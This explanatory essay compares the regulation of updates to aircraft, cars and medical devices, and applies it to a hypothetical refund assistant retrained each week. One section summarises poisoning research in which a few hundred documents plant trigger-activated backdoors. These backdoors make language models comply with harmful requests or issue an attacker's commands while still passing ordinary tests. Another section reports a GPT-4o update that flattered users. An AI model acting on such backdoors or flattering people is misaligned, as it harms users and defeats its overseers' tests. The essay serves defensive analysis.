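Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civilian airspace. He reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B, the standard's previous edition, and judged only six to be harder for adaptive software. The six included the requirements and the test cases, which most of the other evidence depends on. A designer can state precisely how a conventional controller should respond to a command, but it is much harder to state how quickly an adaptive controller should learn to fly an aircraft with damage that nobody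 has specified.

Jacklin explains that high learning rates often cause rapid oscillations, especially when measurements are noisy. A controller that already works well also produces very small errors, which leave it little to learn from. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances to help it learn, but these make the aircraft fly less smoothly.

Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a report for NASA, found that adaptive systems conflict with civil certification's assumption that someone has completely specified and verified a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA, add that a learned setting can take infinitely many values even within a limited range. A tester may not know what result to expect, because it depends on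 what the system has learned so far.

Wilkinson and colleagues still thought certification was possible. They wanted designers to keep each learned parameter within a verifiable range, detect any violation and fall back to something safe. Mathematical analysis would replace much of the testing, but it needed ways to group learned states that behave alike and to measure how many of them the checks had covered. Neither existed at the time. According to a later NASA presentation, *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, it was still unclear whether AI-enabled systems had any path to certification.

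Aircraft that need different settings in different conditions mostly use gain scheduling instead. Engineers calculate and test a set of settings for each of a fixed number of flight conditions, and the computer selects one according to speed, altitude and other conditions. Eight speeds, six altitudes and three flap positions would require 144 tested sets. The refund company could do this too, with one tested adapter for most of the year and another for the weeks after Christmas. Gain scheduling can't handle conditions that nobody foresaw, though, which is why NASA wanted a system that could learn.

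### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Another approach, which engineers call run-time assurance, is to leave the learning system unverified and verify something simpler that can overrule it. Clark (2013), introducing a study for the US Air Force, argued for this approach because testing every possible state of an adaptive system beforehand is impossible.

The standards body ASTM describes the components of a run-time assurance system in F3269-21, a standard for unmanned aircraft. An input manager handles the incoming data. A safety monitor watches the complex controller, and a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function if the aircraft gets too close to a limit. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the goal was for the FAA to accept that operators could keep developing the complex controller without recertifying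 the aircraft.

Suppose a drone may not fly above 120 metres. The switch takes *t* seconds to act, and the recovery function can slow the climb by *a* metres per second every second. If the drone is climbing at speed *v*, the monitor must intervene at a height of

120 − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, a drone climbing at 5 metres per second needs 7.5 metres to stop, so the monitor must act at 112.5 metres to keep it below 120. At 10 metres per second, it must act at 95 metres. This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without redoing it. However, the monitor will sometimes intervene unnecessarily, for instance when the controller was about to level off at 115 metres.

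Run-time assurance depends on having a backup that works when the monitor switches to it. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist Rushby describes a certified controller that takes over when an untrusted one reaches a "guardrail". He thinks engineers more or less know how to certify this for an intact aircraft. After serious damage, however, the certified controller may no longer be able to fly the aircraft, so the guardrail must be removed, and someone or something has to decide when the damage is bad enough to do so. Rushby considers an automatic decision impossible to certify and doubts that pilots would use a manual switch.

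The refund company has a similar problem on a smaller scale. People can deal with almost any request, so they can take over unusual cases. But if a whole adapter goes wrong, the backup has to be an earlier adapter that the company has already approved, because replacing the assistant would take too many people. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a week and a person needs three minutes for each, the work would take 5,000 hours a week, or 125 people working 40 hours each.

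### Plans that regulators accept in advance

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The provider can specify certain changes to the system and its performance at the time of the first conformity assessment. If the technical documentation describes these changes, they don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment.

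The provider has to describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will keep complying. That should rule out a plan saying only that "the weights may change in response to feedback". But a provider that assesses its own system can propose a wide range of changes and approve it itself.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews such plans before the device goes on sale. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve "predetermined change control plans". The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks the company to describe the planned modifications and set out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates. It also asks the company to assess the benefits and risks of the modifications, both separately and together, which deals with the problem the FAA raised about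 trims.

For example, software that looks for strokes on brain scans might have a plan for retraining on images from new scanners. The company could release a retrained version without a new submission if it still found at least 92% of the strokes in a set of scans reserved for testing. An update that added tumour detection would need a new submission. Of the arrangements for AI, this is probably the best model for the refund assistant, because somebody other than the developer examines the range of changes and the tests before the first update.

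### A plan for the refund assistant

The refund company's engineers could propose the following plan to the finance department.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| What may change | The adapter's weights, once a week, using the approved training program and settings; the return period, between 30 and 90 days |
| What needs a new approval | Any change to the main model, system prompt, tools, training program or refund limits |
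| Limits in ordinary code | At most $50 per refund and $100,000 a day; a completed order lookup; one refund per order |
| Test gate | At least 93% correct, at most 2 points below the approved version, and within a separate error limit for each kind of request |
| Failed adapters | One further attempt that week, tested on fresh requests |
| Too little data | No retraining in a week with fewer than 1,000 corrections |
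| Stop conditions | Two failed weeks in a row; a day that reaches the cap; a refund rate outside 15% to 25%; a serious fault that the tests missed |
| Expiry | Six months |

If a stop condition applies, retraining pauses and the finance department decides whether the plan still makes sense.

The daily cap is necessary because the assistant could otherwise pay 100,000 refunds of $50 in a week, a total of $5 million, without breaking the limit on any single refund. Suppose it normally pays 20,000 refunds a week, averaging $25, or about $71,000 a day. A cap of $100,000 leaves room for busy days and limits the total for any week to $700,000.

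The limits in code would not stop an assistant from refusing every customer, so the refund rate has a lower limit to catch that. This check is crude because the company could refund the right number of people but choose the wrong ones. The test gate therefore also has to cover wrongful refusals.

The limit on attempts stops engineers from training adapters until a bad one passes by luck. If each bad adapter has a one-in-five chance of passing, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will pass (1 − 0.8³). The rule about two failed weeks should cause few false alarms. If a sound process fails one week in ten, it will fail two weeks in a row about once every 110 weeks. The minimum number of corrections serves the same purpose as NASA's dead zones, by keeping the assistant from learning from a handful of odd cases.

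The finance department should consider the worst adapter that the plan would allow, because approving the plan means approving that adapter too. An assistant that is 2 points worse than the approved version makes 2,000 more mistakes a week. If they were all unjustified refunds of average size, they would cost $50,000 a week. If that is too much, the department should make the gate stricter before approving the plan.

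### Can limits cover text and tools?

A refund is easy to limit because it is a number. Most of what the assistant produces is text, though, and no short program can tell whether a paragraph is misleading. The assistant could still promise a customer a $400 refund that the refund program would block.

Ordinary code can deal with part of this. It can compare every dollar amount and date in a reply with the order record and hold back any reply that doesn't match. It will miss "we'll cover the whole cost of your trip", which contains no number.

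The company could have a second AI model check the replies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a false promise, and the checker catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. Of 100,000 replies a week, 100 are bad and 5 of them get through. The checker also flags about 2,000 good replies, so reviewing everything it flags, at a minute each, takes about 35 hours a week. That may well be worth doing, but the checker is not a protection mechanism in the FAA's sense, because retraining can change how the assistant phrases a promise, and the checker may then catch only 80%. The company would have to test the checker again with every new adapter.

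The FAA handled displays differently. If information came from user-modifiable software and had no separate approval, the display generally had to mark it as "advisory data only". The label had to come from a part of the software that the airline couldn't change. The crew also had to be able to check the information elsewhere, unless a misleading value could do only minor harm or the crew didn't use it in any procedure. For the assistant, ordinary code could similarly produce an official decision on the order page and a label on the chat that points to that decision.

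However, customers lack the training that crews have, and a label may not protect the company. In the Air Canada case, the airline argued that the passenger could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Tools are easier to control than text, because each call has a name and a few values that a program can inspect. The difficulty is in combinations of calls, as it was with combinations of trims. An assistant may have permission to change a delivery address and to send a replacement for a lost parcel. If it does one and then the other for a fraudster, the company loses the goods even though the assistant broke neither rule.

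With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, even before counting the values in each call. The company can follow the FAA's approach and approve a dozen sequences that it has tested, with ordinary code rejecting the rest. Customers with unusual problems would then have to wait for a human. Nobody could draw up such a list for an assistant that writes and runs its own programs, so the company could only approve limits on what those programs can access, such as one customer's order but not the whole database.

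## Protecting the update channel and the training data from attack

The finance department's plan limits what the engineers may change, but it assumes that the weekly corrections are made honestly and that the adapter on the servers really came from the company. An attacker could exploit either assumption. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to deal with attackers, and aircraft makers use the security standard DO-326A. Regulation 155 doesn't mention training data, but one entry in its list of threats describes poisoned corrections quite closely.

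### How Regulation 155 works

The authority assesses the manufacturer first. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker must show that its cyber security management system (CSMS) covers development, production and the period until the last car of the type is off the road. The carmaker needs processes for finding, rating and treating risks, testing the result and keeping the assessment up to date. It must also manage risks from suppliers. Because suppliers can't get an approval under the Regulation themselves, the Vehicle Certification Agency expects the carmaker to pass its security requirements on to them.

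The CSMS certificate lasts at most three years, like the SUMS certificate for updates. If the CSMS certificate lapses, the authority has to reconsider the vehicle approvals that depend on it and may withdraw them, whereas approvals under Regulation 156 stay valid without a SUMS certificate. The difference makes sense because steering software keeps working when updates stop, but becomes less secure as attackers find new ways in.

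Next, the carmaker must assess the risks to the vehicle type, looking at the individual parts, how they interact and which outside systems they connect to. It must consider every threat in the Regulation's Annex 5 and apply the relevant mitigations listed there. If a listed mitigation isn't good enough for a particular risk, the carmaker must find another. It must then test whether its protections work.

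The authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a car. It tests only a sample of the protections, mainly those against risks that the carmaker rated as high. This is a weak point, because if the carmaker underrates a risk, anyone is less likely to test for it. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker ignored a listed threat or did too little testing of its own.

After approval, the carmaker has to keep monitoring registered cars for attacks and respond "within a reasonable timeframe", which the Regulation doesn't define. The cars must log data that investigators can use after an attack. At least once a year, the carmaker reports what it has found and confirms that its protections still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the CSMS certificate.

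These duties can outlast the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what legal basis there was for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens to the cars' safety if the manufacturer goes out of business.

### Threats to updates and what a signature can do

Annex 5 lists 30 broad threats, two of which concern updates. It divides them into these examples:

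| Threat | Required mitigation |
|---|---|
| Someone forges an update, whether the car receives it wirelessly or in a garage | Secure update procedures |
| Someone alters the software before the update process begins, and the process itself works correctly | Secure update procedures |
| Someone gets hold of the software provider's cryptographic keys | Secure storage for keys, for instance in special hardware |
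| Someone blocks the update server, so cars can't get an urgent repair | Security controls on the servers, and a way to recover from an outage |

Secure update procedures usually rely on digital signatures. The carmaker computes a hash of the update and signs the hash with a private key. The car checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make signatures.

A toy version uses 7 as the private key and 3 as the public key, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. If the hash is 4, the carmaker calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and sends 16 as the signature. The car calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the same as the hash of the file it received. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the two would not match and the car would reject the update. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, because anyone can work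 out the private key from numbers this small.

If a car checks only an update's signature, an attacker can resend an old update with a genuine signature to bring back a fault that the carmaker has since repaired. The car therefore also needs to check the release number. Annex 5 lists this method separately, under attacks on communication.

A signature also doesn't help if someone alters the steering software before the carmaker signs it. Annex 5 prescribes secure update procedures for this threat too, which is odd, because the update process is already working in this case. The carmaker has to control who can change the software before it is signed, and the annex's entries on dishonest staff and compromised parts are more useful for that.

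### The amendments due for a vote in March 2027

The UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted two sets of changes to Regulation 155 in September 2026. Both will go to a vote in March 2027 as draft Supplement 4.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) records a change that clarifies the scope of the Regulation and matters most to firms that convert vehicles, for instance by turning a van into a camper. The May version exempted equipment from further assessment if it had negligible cyber risk and connected only through an approved interface. It also exempted ordinary appliances that draw only power from the vehicle, such as an unmodified fridge. Under the accompanying guidance, other conversions need a new approval unless the manufacturer has clear evidence that the original one still holds.

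The more controversial change is a joint proposal by Germany, the UK and three other countries to have the same authority issue the CSMS certificate and the type approval. The sponsors argued that this would also clarify who should receive the carmaker's reports. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026), the industry associations objected that several authorities would approve the same management system. A carmaker with approvals from four countries might need four audits of one security department. The associations also thought the legal consequences of challenging a certificate were unclear.

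The UN's task force on cyber security discussed the rule on 3 September without reaching consensus. Less than three weeks later, GRVA adopted an amended version, which also covers SUMS certificates under Regulation 156.

The sponsors were right that reports have to reach an authority that can act on them, but there was a simpler way to ensure this. GlobalAutoRegs shows that the carmakers and suppliers had proposed in June that every authority involved should receive the reports, and that an authority could refuse approval if it received too little information about a CSMS that another authority had certified.

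The UK has pointed out a different gap, which is more relevant to AI. Regulation 155 makes carmakers manage risks from their suppliers, but a firm that runs a fleet of automated taxis is a customer. Someone who broke into that firm's computers could send unauthorised requests to the cars. The UK wants Annex 5 to cover this risk. The task force didn't get to the proposal in September, but it invited members to consider a general refresh of the annex. The refund assistant's customers also help to train it through their corrections.

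### Aviation's security standard

EASA has had cyber security rules for certifying aircraft, engines and propellers since January 2021. AIA says EASA's guidance classifies a change as major if it could allow unauthorised electronic access, even on an aircraft that EASA approved before the rules existed. In 2022, the FAA was imposing equivalent requirements through special conditions while it prepared its own rule.

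DO-326A describes the security process for airworthiness, including how to analyse the impact of a change. AIA found that this analysis didn't fit the one software developers use, where the amount of work depends on what the change affects. Under DO-326A, the documents a developer must submit depend instead on how serious an attack on the product could be, whatever the change. If an attack on the aircraft display could be hazardous, a new font would need the same documents as a new wireless link.

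The method is also awkward to apply to older aircraft. If nobody has assessed how serious an attack on a system could be, the developer may have to do that first, and the assessment may have to include other systems through which an attack could spread. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE agreed to revise DO-326A and planned to finish in 2024.

For a retrained model, though, DO-326A's approach looks more reasonable. The refund company can't show that a weekly adapter leaves most behaviour unchanged, so the worst thing an attacker could do with the assistant is a fair guide to how much evidence to require. The company can still use the software developers' method for one kind of change, a change in who can influence the training. If it hires an outside firm to review corrections, new people can influence what the adapter learns. By analogy with EASA's guidance, that would be a major change,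 and so would the original decision to learn from customers.

### Corrections as part of the update channel

The refund company should sign every adapter, since signing takes almost no effort. But the signature proves only that the file came from the company's release system. The adapter learns from customers who report wrong decisions and from labellers, the staff who decide which reports are right. If either group supplies false corrections, the company will train on them, sign the result and deliver it securely to its own servers. This is the Annex 5 threat in which someone alters the software before the update process begins, even though the process itself is sound.

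Thousands of honest corrections may not cancel out a few false ones. Suppose the three-weight model, which pays a refund when a request scores at least 0.9, has a fourth weight, starting at zero, for a phrase that honest customers never use. Each false correction to a request containing only that phrase adds 0.2 to the weight, so after five of them the phrase scores 1.0 and is enough for a refund by itself. The next 5,000 honest corrections about late parcels and damaged items don't change that weight, because those requests don't contain the phrase.

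A real adapter has no separate weight for each phrase, so training on honest data probably weakens a false lesson somewhat. Experiments on larger models suggest that this happens slowly.

### How much poisoned data it takes

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the models a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

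Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked for every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

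In a test closer to what the refund company does, the same team fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

The result is limited because the study tested gibberish output, which is easy to teach and does little damage. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

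An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of being included in the training data. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take comments on about 192,000 pages. That is a lot of work by hand, but feasible with automated commenting.

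An attacker could get false data into the refund company's training set much more easily, because the company asks for corrections and intends to train on them. If it used half of the corrections it received, the attacker would need to submit only about 500 false ones to get 250 into the training set.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, issuing an attacker's command. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user might well include in a request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model, which had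 0.6 billion weights.

The first figure overstates the risk from any single request because it covers 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce that figure (1 − 0.92³² = 93%). But a deployed agent gets many requests, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

With a rarer trigger, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the training text to 2,500 documents reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single model, though, and the three models trained at the higher dose averaged only 10.5%. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poison than making it produce gibberish, so 250 documents shouldn't be treated as a universal threshold.

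Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor, which is the most worrying result for the refund company. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and they almost never issued the command without the trigger. The company's weekly tests would miss a backdoor like this unless one of the test requests contained the trigger. The backdoor may also have already been in the main model when the company bought it, in which case checking the company's own corrections won't help.

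Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions before they run is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. The separate refund program already does this, and it rejects a $400 refund whether the cause is a backdoor, a bad correction or an ordinary mistake.

### Threats to the refund assistant

| Threat | Safeguard | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Customers submit false corrections | Count one correction per order, check each against the returns policy, and look for groups of similar corrections from new accounts | A patient attacker with many real orders, and corrections that look reasonable one at a time |
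| Someone bribes or hacks a labeller | Record who approved each correction, and have a second person check a random sample | A few false labels a week, or two labellers working together |
| Someone replaces the adapter on the servers | Check the signature and release number at loading, and keep the key in secure hardware | Misuse of the key by authorised staff, and a poisoned adapter that the company signed itself |
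| The assistant reveals one customer's data to another | Remove names, addresses and order numbers before training | Details that the filter misses, or a story unusual enough to identify someone |

Random checks are better at catching a malicious labeller who approves many false corrections at once than one who approves a few at a time. Suppose each labeller approves 500 corrections a week and a colleague rechecks 25 of them. If 50 of the 500 are false, the colleague has a 93% chance of seeing at least one. If only 5 are false, the chance is 23%. At 5 a week, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 92% over ten weeks, but by then about 50 false corrections have gone into training.

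Those 50 do more harm if each new adapter builds on the last one. If the company instead starts from the frozen main model every week and uses only that week's corrections, an attacker has to get enough false corrections through in a single week. But the assistant would also lose what it learned from genuine corrections in earlier weeks, so the company would need to keep a permanent set of corrections that it had checked with special care.

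The finance department can test the defences much as an authority tests a car. It could submit 20 corrections it knows to be false, count how many reach the training set, and remove them before training starts. If none gets through, the department can be 95% confident that the checks miss fewer than 14% of false corrections of that kind (0.86²⁰ is about 5%). A clever attacker's corrections may be harder to spot.

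The correct answers for the weekly tests should come from the returns policy and be checked by people who don't label corrections. Otherwise a dishonest labeller could teach the adapter a false rule and also mark that rule as correct in the tests.

Leaks of personal data need a different test, because an assistant can decide every refund correctly and still repeat somebody's address. Annex 5 has an entry for personal data that leaks when a car changes hands. The assistant has a new user in every conversation, so the risk is constant. The company can add 20 invented customers to the training data, each with a random six-digit code, and then try to extract the codes from the adapter. A single guess would be right one time in a million, so even one correct answer in a few hundred tries would be strong evidence that the adapter memorises its training data. In that case, the company shouldn't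 release the adapter, because it has probably memorised details about real customers too.

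## Releasing an update, watching it and withdrawing it

This week's adapter may have a fault that nobody thought to test for, even if it has passed its tests, fits the plan that the finance department approved, and carries a valid signature. The refund company therefore has to decide how many customers get the adapter first, how to detect a fault, and how to withdraw the adapter.

### Installing an update in a car

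Regulation 156 requires a record of each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those systems have type approval, and whether the carmaker sought an approval. The record must also state how and under what conditions a car may install the update, and must confirm that the installation will be safe and secure.

Before a wireless installation, the owner or driver must be able to find out what the update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the car must be able to report whether the installation succeeded. If installing the software while driving could be dangerous, the carmaker must make sure that nobody can drive the car until the installation has finished. Zastrow notes that the car also needs enough power to complete the installation.

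If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state, which Regulation 156 defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". A common way to make the return possible is to give the computer two areas of memory. The car keeps running from the first while it writes the new software to the second, and switches over only once the new copy passes its checks. If the new copy doesn't start, the car goes back to the first.

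The refund company can easily do the same, since an adapter takes up only 40 megabytes. But this protects only against a failed installation, so nothing switches the car back if new steering software installs correctly and then steers badly.

### Starting with a few users

The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the standard closest to Regulation 156. Published in 2023, it covers the engineering of vehicle software updates, including the organisation, its servers, the update package and the "campaign" that delivers the package to chosen vehicles.

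A carmaker can release an update in stages, so that a faulty update reaches only a few cars at first. Suppose an update makes one car in 200 lose power on the first day. If 100,000 cars install it at once, about 500 will lose power. If only 1,000 install it, about five will. The chance that at least one does is 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰), so the carmaker can stop the release at that stage. But a fault that affects one car in 100,000 each day has only a 1% chance of appearing among the first 1,000 cars on any given day.

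The refund assistant handles about 14,300 requests a day. Suppose the company sends a random 5% of them, about 714, to the new adapter on the first day, and a fault raises the share of requests that end in a refund from 20% to 25%. An alarm set to go off falsely on one day in 20 would catch this about 94% of the time. The fault would cause about 36 extra refunds that day, compared with 714 if every request went to the new adapter.

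### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes US investigation records. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened while one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. These computers control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

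Airbus traced a possible cause to software version L104 on ELAC B computers. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), described a vulnerability to solar flares that could, in the worst case, move the elevator enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer did not have the problem.

The alert went out on 28 November, 29 days after the incident. It told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued the same day, made this compulsory from the end of 29 November. Airlines could fly an affected aircraft at most three more times, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could fix it.

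Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed work by 1 December. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255 plus any parts.

On most aircraft, a mechanic loaded the old software, L103+, by cable. The mechanic read the part number on both computers, loaded the software onto the first, read the number again to confirm the change, and did the same with the second. Some aircraft needed replacement computers. Reuters' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025) reported that these were generally older jets, and that a shortage of computer chips made it unclear how long they would be out of service.

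Reuters also reported that Airbus didn't know in real time which version each aircraft was running, because airlines' reports arrived late. The first alert contained no serial numbers, so engineers spent a day working out which jets it applied to. At least one large airline had too few of the devices that load the software. Out-of-date records slowed the rollback even though the industry gives every part a number.

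### What investigators learned later

The solar explanation is weaker than it first appeared. Airbus (2025) told the public that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt flight-control data. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), two professors replied that radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. The big solar event came on 11 November, when radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose almost tenfold.

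Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a single particle of ordinary radiation can still flip one bit in a computer's memory. If the bit worth 64 flips in a stored angle of 2 degrees, the angle becomes 66. Designers expect this, so they have several computers do the same calculation and use the majority answer, or they keep three copies of each critical value. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corruption in an hour, and the computer repairs any damage at the end of the hour, the chance that two of the three copies are wrong together is about 3 in 100 million.

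Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but he calls that a guess. The US investigation was still open when he wrote this in May 2026.

He was also surprised that the fault appeared so soon after L104's release. But Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) already offered L104 in February 2024, 20 months before the incident. The fault seems to have been very rare. If 6,000 aircraft flew eight hours a day, they flew about 1.4 million hours between the incident and the alert alone. No practical amount of test flying would have found the fault, though an engineer checking how each new variable was protected might have.

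L104 was a safety improvement. The 2024 digest lists it under better protection of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles in which the aircraft flies safely. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* describes it as a way to reduce loss of control in flight. When airlines removed the fault, they also gave up this added protection, which was probably the right decision given the worst case.

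In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It still bars L104 from the affected aircraft but allows L103+ and later computers, so Airbus can reintroduce the improvement in a sounder form. It also requires changes to the flight manual so that pilots' instructions match the installed software.

### The Jeep 4xe

On the weekend of 11 October 2025, the carmaker Stellantis sent Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids a wireless update meant for their telematics, the system that communicates with the outside world. Some owners installed it without trouble and then lost drive power on the road, some at motorway speed.

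Owners described the failures on forums and social media within hours. Stellantis stopped sending the update, but many cars had already downloaded it. A company representative on a Jeep forum told owners to ignore the installation prompt, or to avoid the hybrid and electric modes if they had already installed the update. Stellantis sent out a fixed version before the weekend was over.

The rules on failed installations would not have helped here, because the update installed successfully and the fault appeared only when people drove. Stellantis also could not fix the cars just by withdrawing the update from its servers, since each car had its own copy. A more cautious first stage might have caught the fault, which was common enough for many owners to notice in a day.

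The update was also supposed to concern communications, but it affected the powertrain. A change impact analysis is meant to find such connections, and the company should have tested whether the car could still drive even if the analysis found none.

### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised their poor ideas, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication.

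OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had made several changes to the training that each looked useful alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The model passed most of the checks. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on serious misuse and other direct harms. None of the tests used to decide whether to release the model measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

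The one warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release. They thought this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

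Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even if the metrics are good. It planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and their known weaknesses.

These changes are sensible, but the trial with users had a deeper problem. It measured whether users were pleased, and training had already rewarded the model for pleasing them. A test that uses the same signal as the training is very unlikely to show that the signal is wrong. The refund company would make this mistake if it trained its adapter on customers' ratings and then watched those ratings for signs of trouble, because an assistant that refunded everyone would get excellent ratings.

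### How each fault came to light

| | A320 | Jeep 4xe | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the fault was noticed | Probably many months | Hours | About two days |
| Who noticed | Crew and passengers, then investigators | Owners | Users and OpenAI's staff |
| From first clear sign to corrective action | 29 days | About a day | Less than a day |
| Time to correct most copies | Three days | Unclear, since each car had to install the repair | About 24 hours |
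| What replaced the faulty version | The previous version | A repaired version | The previous version |

In all three cases, people using the product noticed the fault before the developer's own tests detected it. The A320 fault took by far the longest to diagnose, because investigators had a single brief event to explain. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, any of whom could see the fault in a conversation.

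The time needed to undo an update depended on where the software was running. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could change every user's version without their help. Airbus needed mechanics at airports around the world, but regulators could forbid the aircraft to fly until the work was done. Stellantis needed its customers' help to change the software, and it had no regulator that could forbid them to drive in the meantime. The refund assistant, like GPT-4o, runs on servers its company controls, so the company could load an earlier adapter in minutes.

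### Orders to repair what is already in service

If a design turns out to be unsafe after the authority has issued a type certificate, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict every affected aircraft. Nobody may then operate such an aircraft except as the directive allows. The authority that approved the design normally acts first and others follow, as the FAA has followed EASA.

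US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments. The FAA skipped this step for the A320 because of the danger, and invited comments afterwards. EASA did the same with its emergency directive, but consulted the public for two weeks in April 2026 before replacing it. An immediate order based on limited evidence, followed by a more careful one, seems a good arrangement for AI too.

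Recalls are the counterpart for cars. US manufacturers must repair safety defects free of charge, but owners are usually allowed to keep driving an unrepaired car, and many do for years. Wireless updates help because the owner doesn't have to visit a garage.

Both kinds of order assume that a fault in one vehicle is likely to exist in others of the same design. The FAA has to make that finding before it issues a directive. If 300 shops each had an adapter that learned separately, a fault in one would be little evidence of a fault in the other 299. An authority could order the company to inspect them all but couldn't tell the company which one to replace.

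The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, a power somewhat like an airworthiness directive. For a model on the provider's servers, this could take effect as quickly as the GPT-4o rollback did.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which handle the whole driving task. It adopted them both as UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement, and as Global Technical Regulation 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that only the 1958 agreement requires countries to accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement. The rules don't cover driver assistance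 systems, such as Tesla's supervised system.

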